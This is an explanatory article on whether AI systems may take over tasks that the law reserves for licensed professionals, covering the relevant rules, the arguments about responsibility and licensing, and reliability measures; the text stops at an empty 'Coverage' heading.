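# Reliability standards for AI doing tasks that certified professionals must perform personally

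## What it means that a professional must do a task personally

In most countries the law lets only certified people do certain kinds of work. A licensed prescriber authorises a prescription, an engineer seals the plans for a bridge, and a lawyer signs court filings. Often the law also forbids certified people to delegate the work, even to somebody equally able. AI systems can now do large parts of many such tasks, so regulators and companies have begun to ask whether a system could make the decision itself, how reliable it would have to be, and how anyone could show that it met that standard. The answer depends first on what the existing rules require of the human, and rules that say "personally" require quite different things.

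### Licences, certificates and reserved tasks

A licence is a public authority's permission for a particular person to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It can be very narrow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, a US reactor operator's licence covers only the controls it names at one facility, and the operator cannot transfer it. "Certificate" can mean either a credential, such as the one a US aircraft mechanic holds, or a signed statement, such as the one an expert at a drug company makes about a batch of medicine.

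A professional's scope of practice is the range of tasks their credential allows them to perform. A reserved task is one that the law allows only holders of a given licence or certificate to perform. The credential required for a task need not depend on the task's difficulty. In a letter to an aircraft company, the FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, explained that an ordinary certificated mechanic may check a list of items on an aircraft for the inspection due after 100 hours of flying. Checking the same items on the same aircraft for the yearly inspection requires a mechanic with a further credential, the inspection authorization.

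Many tasks reserved for certified professionals still allow helpers. *Part 43* of the US aviation rules lets a person without a certificate repair an aircraft if a certificated mechanic "personally observes the work being done to the extent necessary" and stays available in person. A personal-performance duty is stricter because the certified person must do the task, or its decisive part, and may not delegate it.

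How much help a duty of personal performance allows depends on what the helper does. A professional who uses a tool still makes the whole decision, as when a mechanic reads a gauge and works out what the reading means. When supervising an assistant, the professional hands over labour but watches the work and makes the decisions. When delegating, the professional hands over the decision itself, to a person or a system. A professional who signs for another's work adopts choices somebody else has already made, and whether that is lawful depends on how much the signer knew and checked. An AI system can fill any of these roles, but it is not a tool if the professional no longer decides anything, even if it is called one.

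### Four meanings of "personally"

An authorised inspector must perform an aircraft's annual inspection personally. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection authorization*, the holder of an inspection authorization (IA) may "perform an annual, or perform or supervise a progressive inspection". Supervising is therefore enough for a progressive inspection, which spreads the checks over a series of stages, but not for an annual one. In a 2015 letter, FAA lawyers told a company's president that an owner or ordinary mechanic could help with an annual inspection by taking off inspection plates and cleaning the aircraft, since the regulations place those jobs before the inspection proper. But "only the holder of an IA may inspect and make airworthiness determinations", so a helper may not examine a wing fitting and declare it sound, even with the authorised inspector standing alongside.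 An earlier FAA letter quotes a 1993 ruling by the US transport safety board that, since only an authorised inspector can perform the inspection, only an authorised inspector can approve the aircraft's return to service afterwards. The 2015 letter deals with human helpers and does not address whether software that finds cracks in photographs counts as a tool or as an unlicensed inspector.

For court filings in the United States, the lawyer must personally supply the judgement. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as it stood in the 1980s, required a lawyer to sign each paper in his or her own name, certifying that he or she had read it and believed, after reasonable inquiry, that it had a basis in fact and law. *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) arose from a copyright suit in which the lawyer Ray LeFlore signed papers accusing the defendants of forging his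 client's signature. The trial judge found that the accusation had no basis in fact and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 sanction, first on LeFlore's firm alone and later split equally between the firm and LeFlore. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the rule allowed a court to punish only the individual signer. Justice Scalia wrote that a lawyer "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate" to be satisfied that a paper is sound, because the signature represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

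Under that reasoning, a junior colleague or a program may write the draft, but the signer has to read it and reach his own view. Justice Marshall, dissenting, accepted that the individual signature makes someone take direct responsibility for each filing, and added that it gives the court one person who can answer questions about a paper months or years later. He disagreed about the firm, which he thought would watch its lawyers better if it too could be fined. A 1993 amendment to Rule 11 adopted his position on firms and left the signer's own duty in place.

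US regulations require that a licensed operator "be present at the controls at all times during the operation" of a nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on Being Operator at the Controls of a Nuclear Power Plant* (1976) explains how the Commission interpreted this. The operator needs an unobstructed view of the control panels, may not leave to confer with a colleague until a qualified relief has taken over, and may not look after two reactors at once. An operator can comply without moving a single control, because the regulator wants the operator to be attentive and able to step in.

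Newer US rules let automation take over a small part of this kind of duty. In March 2026 the NRC published a new part of its regulations for commercial reactors. A person still needs a licence to act as an operator, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operator license requirements* (2026), and only licensed people may manipulate the controls. Staff may normally operate other equipment that affects a reactor's power only while a licensed person monitors the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* let an automated control system take that person's place during load following, when the plant's output tracks demand from the grid, provided the system can immediately refuse any demand that would challenge safe operation.

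The fourth meaning is that the professional answers for the result. No batch of medicine may go on sale in the European Union until a Qualified Person, a named expert of the manufacturer or importer, has certified it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), says this person "must personally ensure" that the manufacturer's authorisation permits the certification, that the firm has complied with any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. These duties are almost clerical. A second list of 21 points covers more substantive matters, including test results, supplier audits and the investigation of anything that went wrong. The Qualified Person is responsible for all of these but may delegate the tasks to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties", and may rely on the company's quality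 system as long as there is continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. A Qualified Person can therefore lawfully certify a batch without having tested any of it, but the European Commission has written that Qualified Persons may delegate the responsibility itself "only to other Qualified Person(s)".

### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug manufacture

Much of the checking behind a batch certificate can be delegated, so AI could do a good deal of it while a person still signs. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on draft rules for such uses, PIC/S's *Annex 22*. The draft covers "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it accepts only models that have stopped learning and always give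 the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In less critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for checking that the output suits its purpose.

A model that meets those conditions must also meet acceptance criteria "at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces". A company therefore has to measure how well its own people do the job before a model can take over, and many may never have done so. The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly where a human operator makes the decision, but the company must then monitor that operator's training and consistency as it would in any manual process, and it may have to review every output.

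The ban on generative AI in critical uses may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reported that several respondents to the consultation favoured allowing such models, and that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion and scheduled an expert workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting that June put the annex's publication in early 2027. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari wrote that the text was still a draft in November 2026 and had received about 1,300 comments. The draft has no clause on the Qualified Person, so the duty to certify under Annex 16 stays the same whether or not the ban is kept.

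### Responsible charge in engineering

Engineering boards in the United States call this personal duty "responsible charge", which combines judgement with answering for the result. Engineers may seal a plan only if they were in responsible charge of the work. The California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* relates the term to how much control an engineer keeps while directing the work, and to the decisions that only an engineer may make, namely those that "could create a hazard to life, health, property, or public welfare".

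California judges whether an engineer was in responsible charge by whether he or she can answer questions from other licensed engineers who are fully competent in the same field. The questions might concern the design criteria, the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of the alternatives, and the answers must be detailed enough to leave little doubt about the engineer's technical knowledge. The engineer does not have to prove that the decisions were right, only that he or she "made, or reviewed and approved, them" and knew enough about the project to do so.

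The phrase "reviewed and approved" covers work done by other people. California also allows a successor to take over a project when the first engineer is unavailable, or to adapt an earlier design to a new site, as long as the successor exercises the same control and can answer the same questions. Read literally, the test would also allow an engineer to approve an AI system's design if she had studied it until she could answer for every decision in it. But California last amended the section in 2005, and its drafters did not have that case in mind.

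The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as one more software tool in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). Engineers may use it if they review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles, and they remain responsible for whatever they seal. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate.

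North Carolina requires considerably more. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires the engineer to oversee all the data that goes into the system, keep records of inputs and outputs, and take part while the work develops, so carefully reviewing the finished plan is not enough. The engineer must also "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

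That last demand is a different kind of test from California's. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding it. An engineer might use conventional software to confirm that an unusual roof truss carries its loads, and be able to explain why it does, even though she could never have picked it out of the millions of possible trusses. She would pass California's questions. Whether she satisfies North Carolina depends on what "reproducing" means, which the board does not define. If it means redoing the calculations that support the design, she probably complies. If it means arriving at the design unaided, engineers may use AI only for work they could have done without it, however strong the evidence that the system is reliable. The first reading seems more workable. Under either reading, North Carolina requires something of the engineer because AI was used, which Texas declined to do.

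The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, takes a position closer to that of Texas. In a position statement adopted in 2025, it described AI as "a tool to assist, not replace, professional judgment". It called for independent checks on AI outputs before anyone relies on them, and for clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. It also urged member boards to write their own rules. The statement does not bind engineers by itself. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to licensees as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), with a covering letter noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

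The most detailed treatment is PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator of engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. The evidence it requires depends on the type of tool. An engineer who uses a custom-built model must be able to show where its data came from and how it was verified. This is often impossible with a commercial language model because the developer does not disclose the training data. The engineer must then look into the vendor, consider the tool's known limitations and compensate for the missing information with more human review. PEGNL also expects engineers to test tools on problems with known answers. Engineers remain responsible for their work even when a tool does well on these tests, and they cannot blame the software if they face discipline.

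Texas, North Carolina and NCEES do agree that an engineer may not use AI to take on work outside his or her own field of competence, however good the system is at that work.

### Autonomous and assistive use

Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online gives an example that distinguishes two ways of using the same system. A drug manufacturer had built an AI tool to classify deviations, which are incidents where production departs from its procedures. The tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and corrective action. The quality team then approved each classification. This use is assistive because a professional decides each case.

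When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results, they found that the model had always rated one site's deviations medium or low. The model was trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave the site's incidents lower scores because their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile". Some of the incidents should have been rated high risk, but each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it.

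Suppose the company had instead let the tool file each classification and start the matching response, with nobody reading the incident first. The same software would then be in autonomous use, because its decision would take effect before any professional had reviewed the case. The periodic comparison that exposed the fault would not make the use assistive, since the company would already have acted on the decisions. A company can also combine the two. The draft Annex 22 suggests that a model might mark cases as "undecided" when its confidence is very low. If those cases went to the quality team and the other classifications took effect at once, only the latter use would be autonomous. A Qualified Person may delegate the classification of deviations, so the choice between assistive and autonomous use for that task is largely a matter of quality control. Where the law requires a professional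 to make the decision personally, autonomous use is illegal unless the authorities change or suspend the rule, as Utah has done for its trials of prescribing by AI.

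## Why delegation is forbidden, and which of the reasons reliability can answer

Whether a legislature or regulator should lift a personal-performance duty for an AI system depends on what the duty is for. The simplest argument for lifting it runs like this:

1. The only justification for a personal-performance duty is the protection it gives the people served.
2. The duty protects them by securing competent work.
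3. This system works at least as competently as the professionals.
4. So the duty should not bar the system.

The conclusion follows only if the protection consists entirely of competent work. A patient who receives the right prescription may also want someone to hold accountable if the next one is wrong, or assurance that the prescriber doesn't profit from selling the drug. Reliability data support the claim that the system is competent, but not the rest of the argument. "The people served" must also include more than clients, since investors rely on an audit opinion that someone else pays for, and drivers rely on a bridge engineer they never meet.

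### Competence and the economics of licensing

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the competence reason in a 1963 essay on medical care. Patients cannot test a treatment before they have it, and few people are severely ill often enough to learn from experience. Doctors know far more about the likely results, and both sides know this. So patients hand over much of their freedom of choice and, since they cannot check the work, rely on a general belief that doctors are competent. Arrow thought strict entry requirements exist to reduce patients' uncertainty about what they are getting.

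Leland showed in 1979 how quality can deteriorate in a market where buyers cannot judge it. Suppose half the practitioners in a town offer a treatment that is worth $100 to a patient and costs $80 to provide, while the other half offer one that is worth $30 and costs $20. Patients who cannot tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, $65. The good practitioners cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave, and only the $30 treatment remains. If a licensing rule keeps the low-quality practitioners out, patients will pay up to $100 and the good ones can return. The gain from each treatment, its value minus its cost, rises from $10 to $20, but patients who wanted the cheaper treatment can no longer buy it.

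Leland concluded that minimum standards help in several such markets, and that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that quality generally deteriorates in this way but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. The state could instead certify the good practitioners and let the others keep practicing, which in the example would keep both services on sale. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing.

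Nothing in this reasoning requires the practitioner to be human. Arrow concedes in a footnote that licences guarantee training but not continued good performance, so a regulator that can measure a system's results directly has better evidence than a licence provides. He also observes that patients who paid only for results would not need to worry about how much more the doctor knew than they did.

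The need for competence explains why licence holders must do the work personally. If they could pass their cases to anyone, patients could learn nothing from the licence about who had treated them. The equivalent for an AI system is an assurance that the version deciding the case is the version somebody tested.

Studies disagree about whether licensing raises quality, partly because they cover such different kinds of work. The best evidence that it does comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence cut maternal mortality by 7–8%. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied home improvement jobs booked through a large online platform. It found less competition and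 higher prices in states with stricter requirements, but customers there were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is a weak measure of quality in this case, because a homeowner may not discover dangerous wiring for years.

A study of Uber drivers avoided that weakness by measuring how people drove as well as how passengers rated them. Drivers who started in Houston after deregulation were indistinguishable on both measures from those who had previously held licences, according to CLEAR's *Research*, a digest from an association of licensing bodies.

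*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) compared nurse practitioners with doctors doing the same work. In December 2016 the US Veterans Health Administration allowed nurse practitioners, who have less training than doctors, to treat patients without a doctor's supervision. Using data on 1.1 million emergency visits, the study compared patients who arrived at the same department at similar times but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty. Treatment by a nurse practitioner raised preventable hospitalisations over the next 30 days by 20% and the cost of emergency care by 7%, with no significant effect on deaths. But when a nurse practitioner and a doctor were paired at random, the nurse practitioner was more productive in 38% of pairs. The difference in annual spending between a stronger and a weaker member of the same profession was about three times the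 average difference between the professions.

A credential therefore provides useful information about the average practitioner but rather little about a particular one. This favours testing each AI system individually over judging it by its category. However, none of these studies tests a personal-performance duty itself, because none compares work that licence holders did themselves with work they delegated.

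Some duties may never have had much to do with quality. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) found that a state was significantly more likely to regulate an occupation once its members had formed a professional association. It concluded that both public and private interests had spread licensing. Arrow doubted that professional self-interest could be the main explanation, since restrictions on entry also need public support. If a particular duty exists mainly to protect incomes, a legislature could repeal it whether or not a machine can do the task reliably.

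### Whether judgement is still scarce

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) makes the more radical argument that AI has removed the scarcity of judgement that credentials exist to manage. Lovén claims that models now rank job applicants, draft diagnoses and certify compliance reports at almost no cost per case, contrary to many economists' assumption that AI makes prediction cheap but leaves human judgement expensive. The law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe, but nobody can say what the licence certifies when a model has in substance made the decision. Prices stay high because few people hold licences, even as the cost of the work collapses.

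Lovén suggests several replacements. A narrower credential could cover one AI-assisted workflow, much as a pilot needs a type rating for a particular aircraft in addition to a general certificate. Another credential could make its holder strictly liable for every AI output they sign. Or an auditor could certify the workflow instead of the practitioner.

The argument proves less than it first appears to, because Lovén calls only "competent-looking judgment" abundant. Lovén stresses that AI reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it. If so, checked judgement is as scarce as ever, and proof that somebody has tested the source of a decision becomes more valuable. Credentials that rest on training alone do look weaker, but abundant judgement does not provide a person to blame or an auditor who will stand up to a client.

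### Somebody to blame

When a professional must perform a task personally, a court or licensing board has one person, identified in advance, whom it can blame, such as the lawyer who signs a filing. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be held responsible in this way when a machine decides. Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user is then responsible for harm if the machine works as described, and the maker is responsible if it does not. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules during use, so neither the maker nor the user could have predicted what it would do.

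One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias thinks nobody can justly be blamed when it wrongly tells a patient that he has cancer. An expert could solve the problem by verifying each diagnosis, but Matthias points out that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available.

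In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, rejected all of them, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Matthias's argument is somewhat weaker if a model stops learning before it is approved, as the EU's draft rules would require for critical uses in drug manufacture. Its makers can then test the same model that will make the decisions, although they still cannot predict every case. Simpson and Müller (2015) offer a broader reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They argue that commanders who arm children are responsible for what the children do, because it is negligent to entrust a task to someone who isn't competent to do it, and that entrusting a task to an unfit machine is negligent for the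 same reason.

Simpson and Müller propose that, to be fit for use, a machine must meet a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability required given its costs, its benefits and who bears the risk. If a bridge falls under a load it should have carried, the engineer, the inspector or the user is responsible, but if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is. With medicines, a single case cannot show whether the level has been met. If the limit for an antimalarial drug is one hallucinating patient per 1,000, the regulator needs figures for everybody who took it. Whether or not the drug exceeds that limit, the company is responsible for knowingly selling something that can cause serious harm, even if it deserves no blame.

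If an authorised prescribing system harmed a patient through one of its expected errors, the patient might find that everybody involved had done their job properly. That is uncomfortable, but people harmed by the known side effects of approved drugs are already in the same position, and hardly anybody concludes that the drugs should be illegal. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) would call this a deflationist view, since it uses the word for people who think that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

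Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck is not at fault, yet the parents may demand that he answer for it, because he caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it. By that test, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users of an AI system may all have to answer for harm it causes, so there are too many responsible people.

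*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the trouble this causes with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had serious weaknesses. Many people were responsible, but it was very hard to work out how much each was responsible for.

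The law can address this problem by naming a responsible party in advance, as personal-performance duties already do. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A company could do the same for a prescribing system, and the state could withdraw authorisation as it would a doctor's licence.

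Someone who accepts the blame for an AI system's errors but cannot change the system or switch it off is only a scapegoat, and punishing them makes nobody safer. Insurance can compensate the victim, but a regulator still needs a party it can discipline. A lower error rate would mean the regulator needs such a party less often, but it would not provide one.

### An error-free auditor owned by its client

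Some professionals protect the public by refusing requests from the people who pay them. Arrow noted that courts and insurers rely on doctors to certify illness, and that society expects a doctor's concern for accuracy to outweigh the wish to please a patient. He thought this check was imperfect, because a doctor may find it convenient to order more treatment than the patient needs.

If a company owned an AI system that audited the company's accounts and signed the opinion without ever making an error, whether investors should be content would depend on what counts as an error. If the opinion only had to follow from the records supplied, the company could hide a loss by leaving records out. If the opinion always had to be true of the company's finances, the system would need to be able to demand missing documents, have somebody count the stock in the warehouse, and refuse to sign, and the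 company would have to be unable to stop it. Assuming that the system never makes an error in this second sense therefore means assuming that it is independent of the company that owns it.

Investors would also need to know that the system will stay error-free. The owner could replace the model next year, or run it five times and choose which opinion to publish. A perfect record does not rule out such interference, because the owner may have had no reason to interfere until now. Investors would have more assurance if an outside body held the approved version, logged every run and published every result.

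Human auditors admittedly have a similar problem, since the company they audit usually pays them. An AI system has no career to protect, and if its client could not alter it, it might well refuse to sign where a nervous human would give in. Software can therefore satisfy the independence reason, but that depends on who controls it, not on how many of its opinions are correct.

A gatekeeper's refusal also has to be effective. Automated controls at a nuclear plant can block an unsafe demand from the grid, but a prescribing system's refusal would protect nobody if the patient could try other systems until one wrote the prescription.

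Some duties require the professional to be physically present, as a reactor operator must be at the controls. If the requirement exists so that the professional can notice trouble and step in, a trial can compare a remote or automated system with a person who is present. The trial must include signs of trouble that only someone in the room would notice. For example, a program that reads questionnaires cannot detect the smell of alcohol on a patient's breath, and its accuracy on completed questionnaires does not show how much that matters.

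### Two systems with the same error rate

Two systems with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm if only one of them can explain its decisions. Suppose that both decide on repeat prescriptions and each is wrong in one case in 1,000. If the system that can explain itself wrongly refuses a woman's request, she may learn that her record wrongly lists kidney disease, and she can get it corrected the same afternoon. If the other system makes the same mistake, it is likely to go uncorrected.

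Explanations can also expose faults that affect many cases. The quality team at the drug manufacturer approved low risk ratings for packaging incidents because each rating looked plausible. If the tool's explanations had shown that these ratings were based on the absence of words like "sterile", somebody would probably have noticed much sooner. This only works if the explanation describes how the system actually reached its decision. A convincing but false explanation would make errors harder to challenge.

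A trial could measure both benefits by counting the errors that remain after patients and auditors have had a chance to object, so to that extent explanation is part of reliability.

A trial cannot settle whether somebody is entitled to an explanation even when the decision was right. Kiener separates answering for a harm from explaining it in detail. In his example, a lorry driver may answer adequately by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. A company could answer similarly for a system that cannot explain itself, by saying why it chose the system, how it tested it and what precautions it took. That is probably enough for decisions about blood-pressure tablets. It would not satisfy California's engineering board, which expects an engineer to answer detailed questions about the design, and it should not satisfy a person the state has locked up.

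### Sentencing and psychiatric detention

Criminal sentencing is the hardest case for the claim that a duty to perform a task personally is justified only by the protection it gives. Even if an AI system's sentences were more consistent than those of judges and free of judges' known biases, many people would still object to letting it send anyone to prison.

Part of the objection is about legitimacy, which Lovén describes as the social authority to call a judgement authoritative. Lovén treats it as a shared stock that institutions can deplete, for instance by issuing AI-drafted rulings, and argues that a community will tolerate only so much delegated judgement before it stops treating the results as binding. But authority can be transferred to an AI system. A legislature could empower a sentencing system by statute, and the public might come to accept it. Lovén suggests tracking acceptance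 by measures such as how many people choose a human-only track when an institution offers one. Accuracy might help the system gain acceptance, but would not by itself give it authority.

The other part is about dignity. Sparrow argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He was writing about war, but the argument extends naturally to prison sentences. Someone who is about to lose ten years of his life may reasonably demand that another human being make the decision and take responsibility for it.

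The best reply is that a wrongful sentence is a much greater insult than a correct one from a machine, and that many defendants would choose the more accurate court. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because a machine could spare a person the burden of choosing when every option does some wrong. That would benefit the judge, but it does not answer the prisoner's complaint. The accuracy argument is stronger, but it supports offering defendants the machine and does not show that the state may impose it on those who object.

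Psychiatric detention is easier to divide between a system and a person. Whether a patient has a serious disorder, and how likely he is to harm somebody, are partly questions of fact on which a system might outperform psychiatrists. Whether to confine him, when he may have done nothing wrong, is a separate decision that somebody who has met him could still make using the system's estimate. For renewing a prescription or inspecting an aircraft, protection seems to be nearly all that matters. Few people would feel demeaned to learn that no human had considered their prescription renewal.

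### Doubts about the proof

Detention also shows how difficult it can be to establish that a system is competent. If a hospital detains a patient and he hurts no one, nobody finds out whether he would have hurt someone if he had been free. Competence is even harder to establish in sentencing, because there is no agreed standard for the right sentence apart from what judges do.

Even with good outcome data, a simple comparison can mislead. In the emergency departments that Chan and Chen studied, nurse practitioners were given healthier patients, so they looked better than doctors on preventable hospitalisations in the raw figures. They did worse than doctors once the analysis accounted for how patients were assigned. An AI system that passes its hardest cases to humans would look better than it is for the same reason. Chan and Chen also cite a review of earlier trials, many of which found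 no difference between nurses and doctors, but only one of those trials was large enough to assess whether the care was equivalent.

Defenders of AI can fairly answer that regulators seldom ask people for such proof, since professional licences mainly certify training. Delay also harms people, because in the places Matthias had in mind, the alternative to the machine's diagnosis was no expert diagnosis at all. These doubts are a reason to run larger and better trials where a reference standard exists, and how large they should be is a statistical question. More cases will not help without such a standard.

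| Reason for the duty | What would answer it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Competent work | Performance data | There must be a reference standard, and the version in use must be the version tested |
| Somebody to blame and discipline | A liable party | That party must be able to change or stop the system |
| Independence from employer or client | Structural independence | Past accuracy cannot show that an owner will not interfere |
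| A gatekeeper who can refuse | Structural independence, with performance data on whether it refuses the right cases | People must not be able to shop around for approval |
| Physical presence | Performance data, if the purpose is to observe and step in | Tests must include what only somebody on the spot would notice |
| Explanation | Performance data for the errors it helps to catch; a liable party to answer for harm | Neither gives a person the reasons for the decision itself |
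| Legitimacy | Nothing that a developer can supply | A legislature can grant authority, but the public has to accept it |
| Dignity | Nothing, unless the person freely chooses the machine | The state may be unable to offer a real choice |

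## What reliability means and whose performance sets the standard

To decide whether an AI system does competent work, a regulator needs a measure of competence and someone to compare the system with. The usual measure is average accuracy, the share of test cases the system gets right. Reliability, a stricter measure, is how consistently a system performs a defined task correctly in real use, with errors weighted by the harm they do. Two systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability.

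### Accuracy, consistency, calibration and robustness

Suppose a system that renews prescriptions is right in 95% of cases. It might be wrong about every patient with kidney disease and nobody else. Or it might be wrong about one patient in 20 at random, and decide differently if the same patient applied again. A clinic that knows about the first fault can send kidney patients to a doctor, but no similar rule would catch random errors.

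Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took this distinction from aviation and nuclear engineering and applied it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running every task five times. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded. The score is 0 for a model that succeeds half the time and 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails. The EU's draft rule that critical models in drug manufacture must give the same output for the same input therefore ensures consistency but not correctness.

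If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that all k runs succeed is p^k. A system that renews a patient's prescription every month and gets each renewal right 99% of the time has a 0.99^12, or 89%, chance of getting all twelve renewals in a year right. About one patient in nine would have at least one error that year.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so applying the formula to an average success rate can mislead. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on real medical consultations, which required them to search a patient's record, place orders and write notes. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks in a single run. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed 0.463³, or 10%, of them in all three of its runs. It actually completed 28% in all three runs and failed about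 43% in all three, so another attempt would not have fixed most of its failures.

Newer models still vary between runs. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can work out how a circuit behaves by experimenting on its pins. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra on the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when the circuit was a black box, and by 11.0 when the agent had guidance about the circuit's function.

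A pass-or-fail mark can hide this variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same patient records and instructions five times and compared the orders they placed. With a setting that allowed some randomness, one model's set of orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 28 of those tasks, the runs differed in a recorded value, a dose or what to test for. Yet the benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks. These models were far weaker than the leading ones, so the rates do not apply to commercial products, but the method would work on any system.

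A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful, but it isn't enough to show which answers need checking. A system that reports 95% confidence in every case and is right in 95% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. That requires what researchers call discrimination, which means being more confident when right than when wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

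Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change or a case is unusual. The same models handled failing software tools well, but many did poorly when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Models giving medical advice have the same weakness. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Specialists chose changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases.

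Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall gains in reliability over 24 months, while accuracy rose substantially. They did not test medicine or law. A system that is almost never wrong cannot vary much between runs, so the gap between accuracy and consistency must eventually close. At the accuracy an authorised system would need, unusual cases and the severity of the remaining errors probably matter more than variation between runs.

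### Fewer errors, more harm

The standard way to combine the frequency of errors with their severity is expected harm:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

A system's expected harm is the probability of each kind of error multiplied by its severity, added up over all kinds of error. Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 prescription renewals. System A makes 200 errors, of which 198 are needless refusals and two are renewals of a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. System B makes 50 errors, of which 40 are needless refusals and ten are dangerous renewals. If a needless refusal counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous renewal as 100, A does 398 units of harm and B does 1,040, more than twice as much, even though B makes a quarter as many errors.

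The result depends on the weights. If a dangerous renewal is less than about 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, B becomes the safer system. Somebody therefore has to choose the weights before the test, and the choice is partly ethical.

Wu and colleagues had panels of doctors rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and their scoring counts mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. The researchers chose that ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, not because anybody had judged a severe harm to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. A regulator could use the procedure as a precedent, but should not adopt the ratio.

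The AI advice in that study could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. That share may be somewhat too high, because the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Even so, testing only for dangerous recommendations would miss most of the severe errors.

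Expected harm is itself an average, so a low figure can conceal rare catastrophes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time could still score well. An authorised system would need a separate limit on how often it makes its most severe errors, and when those errors are rare, confirming that it meets the limit takes a great many cases.

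### Coverage

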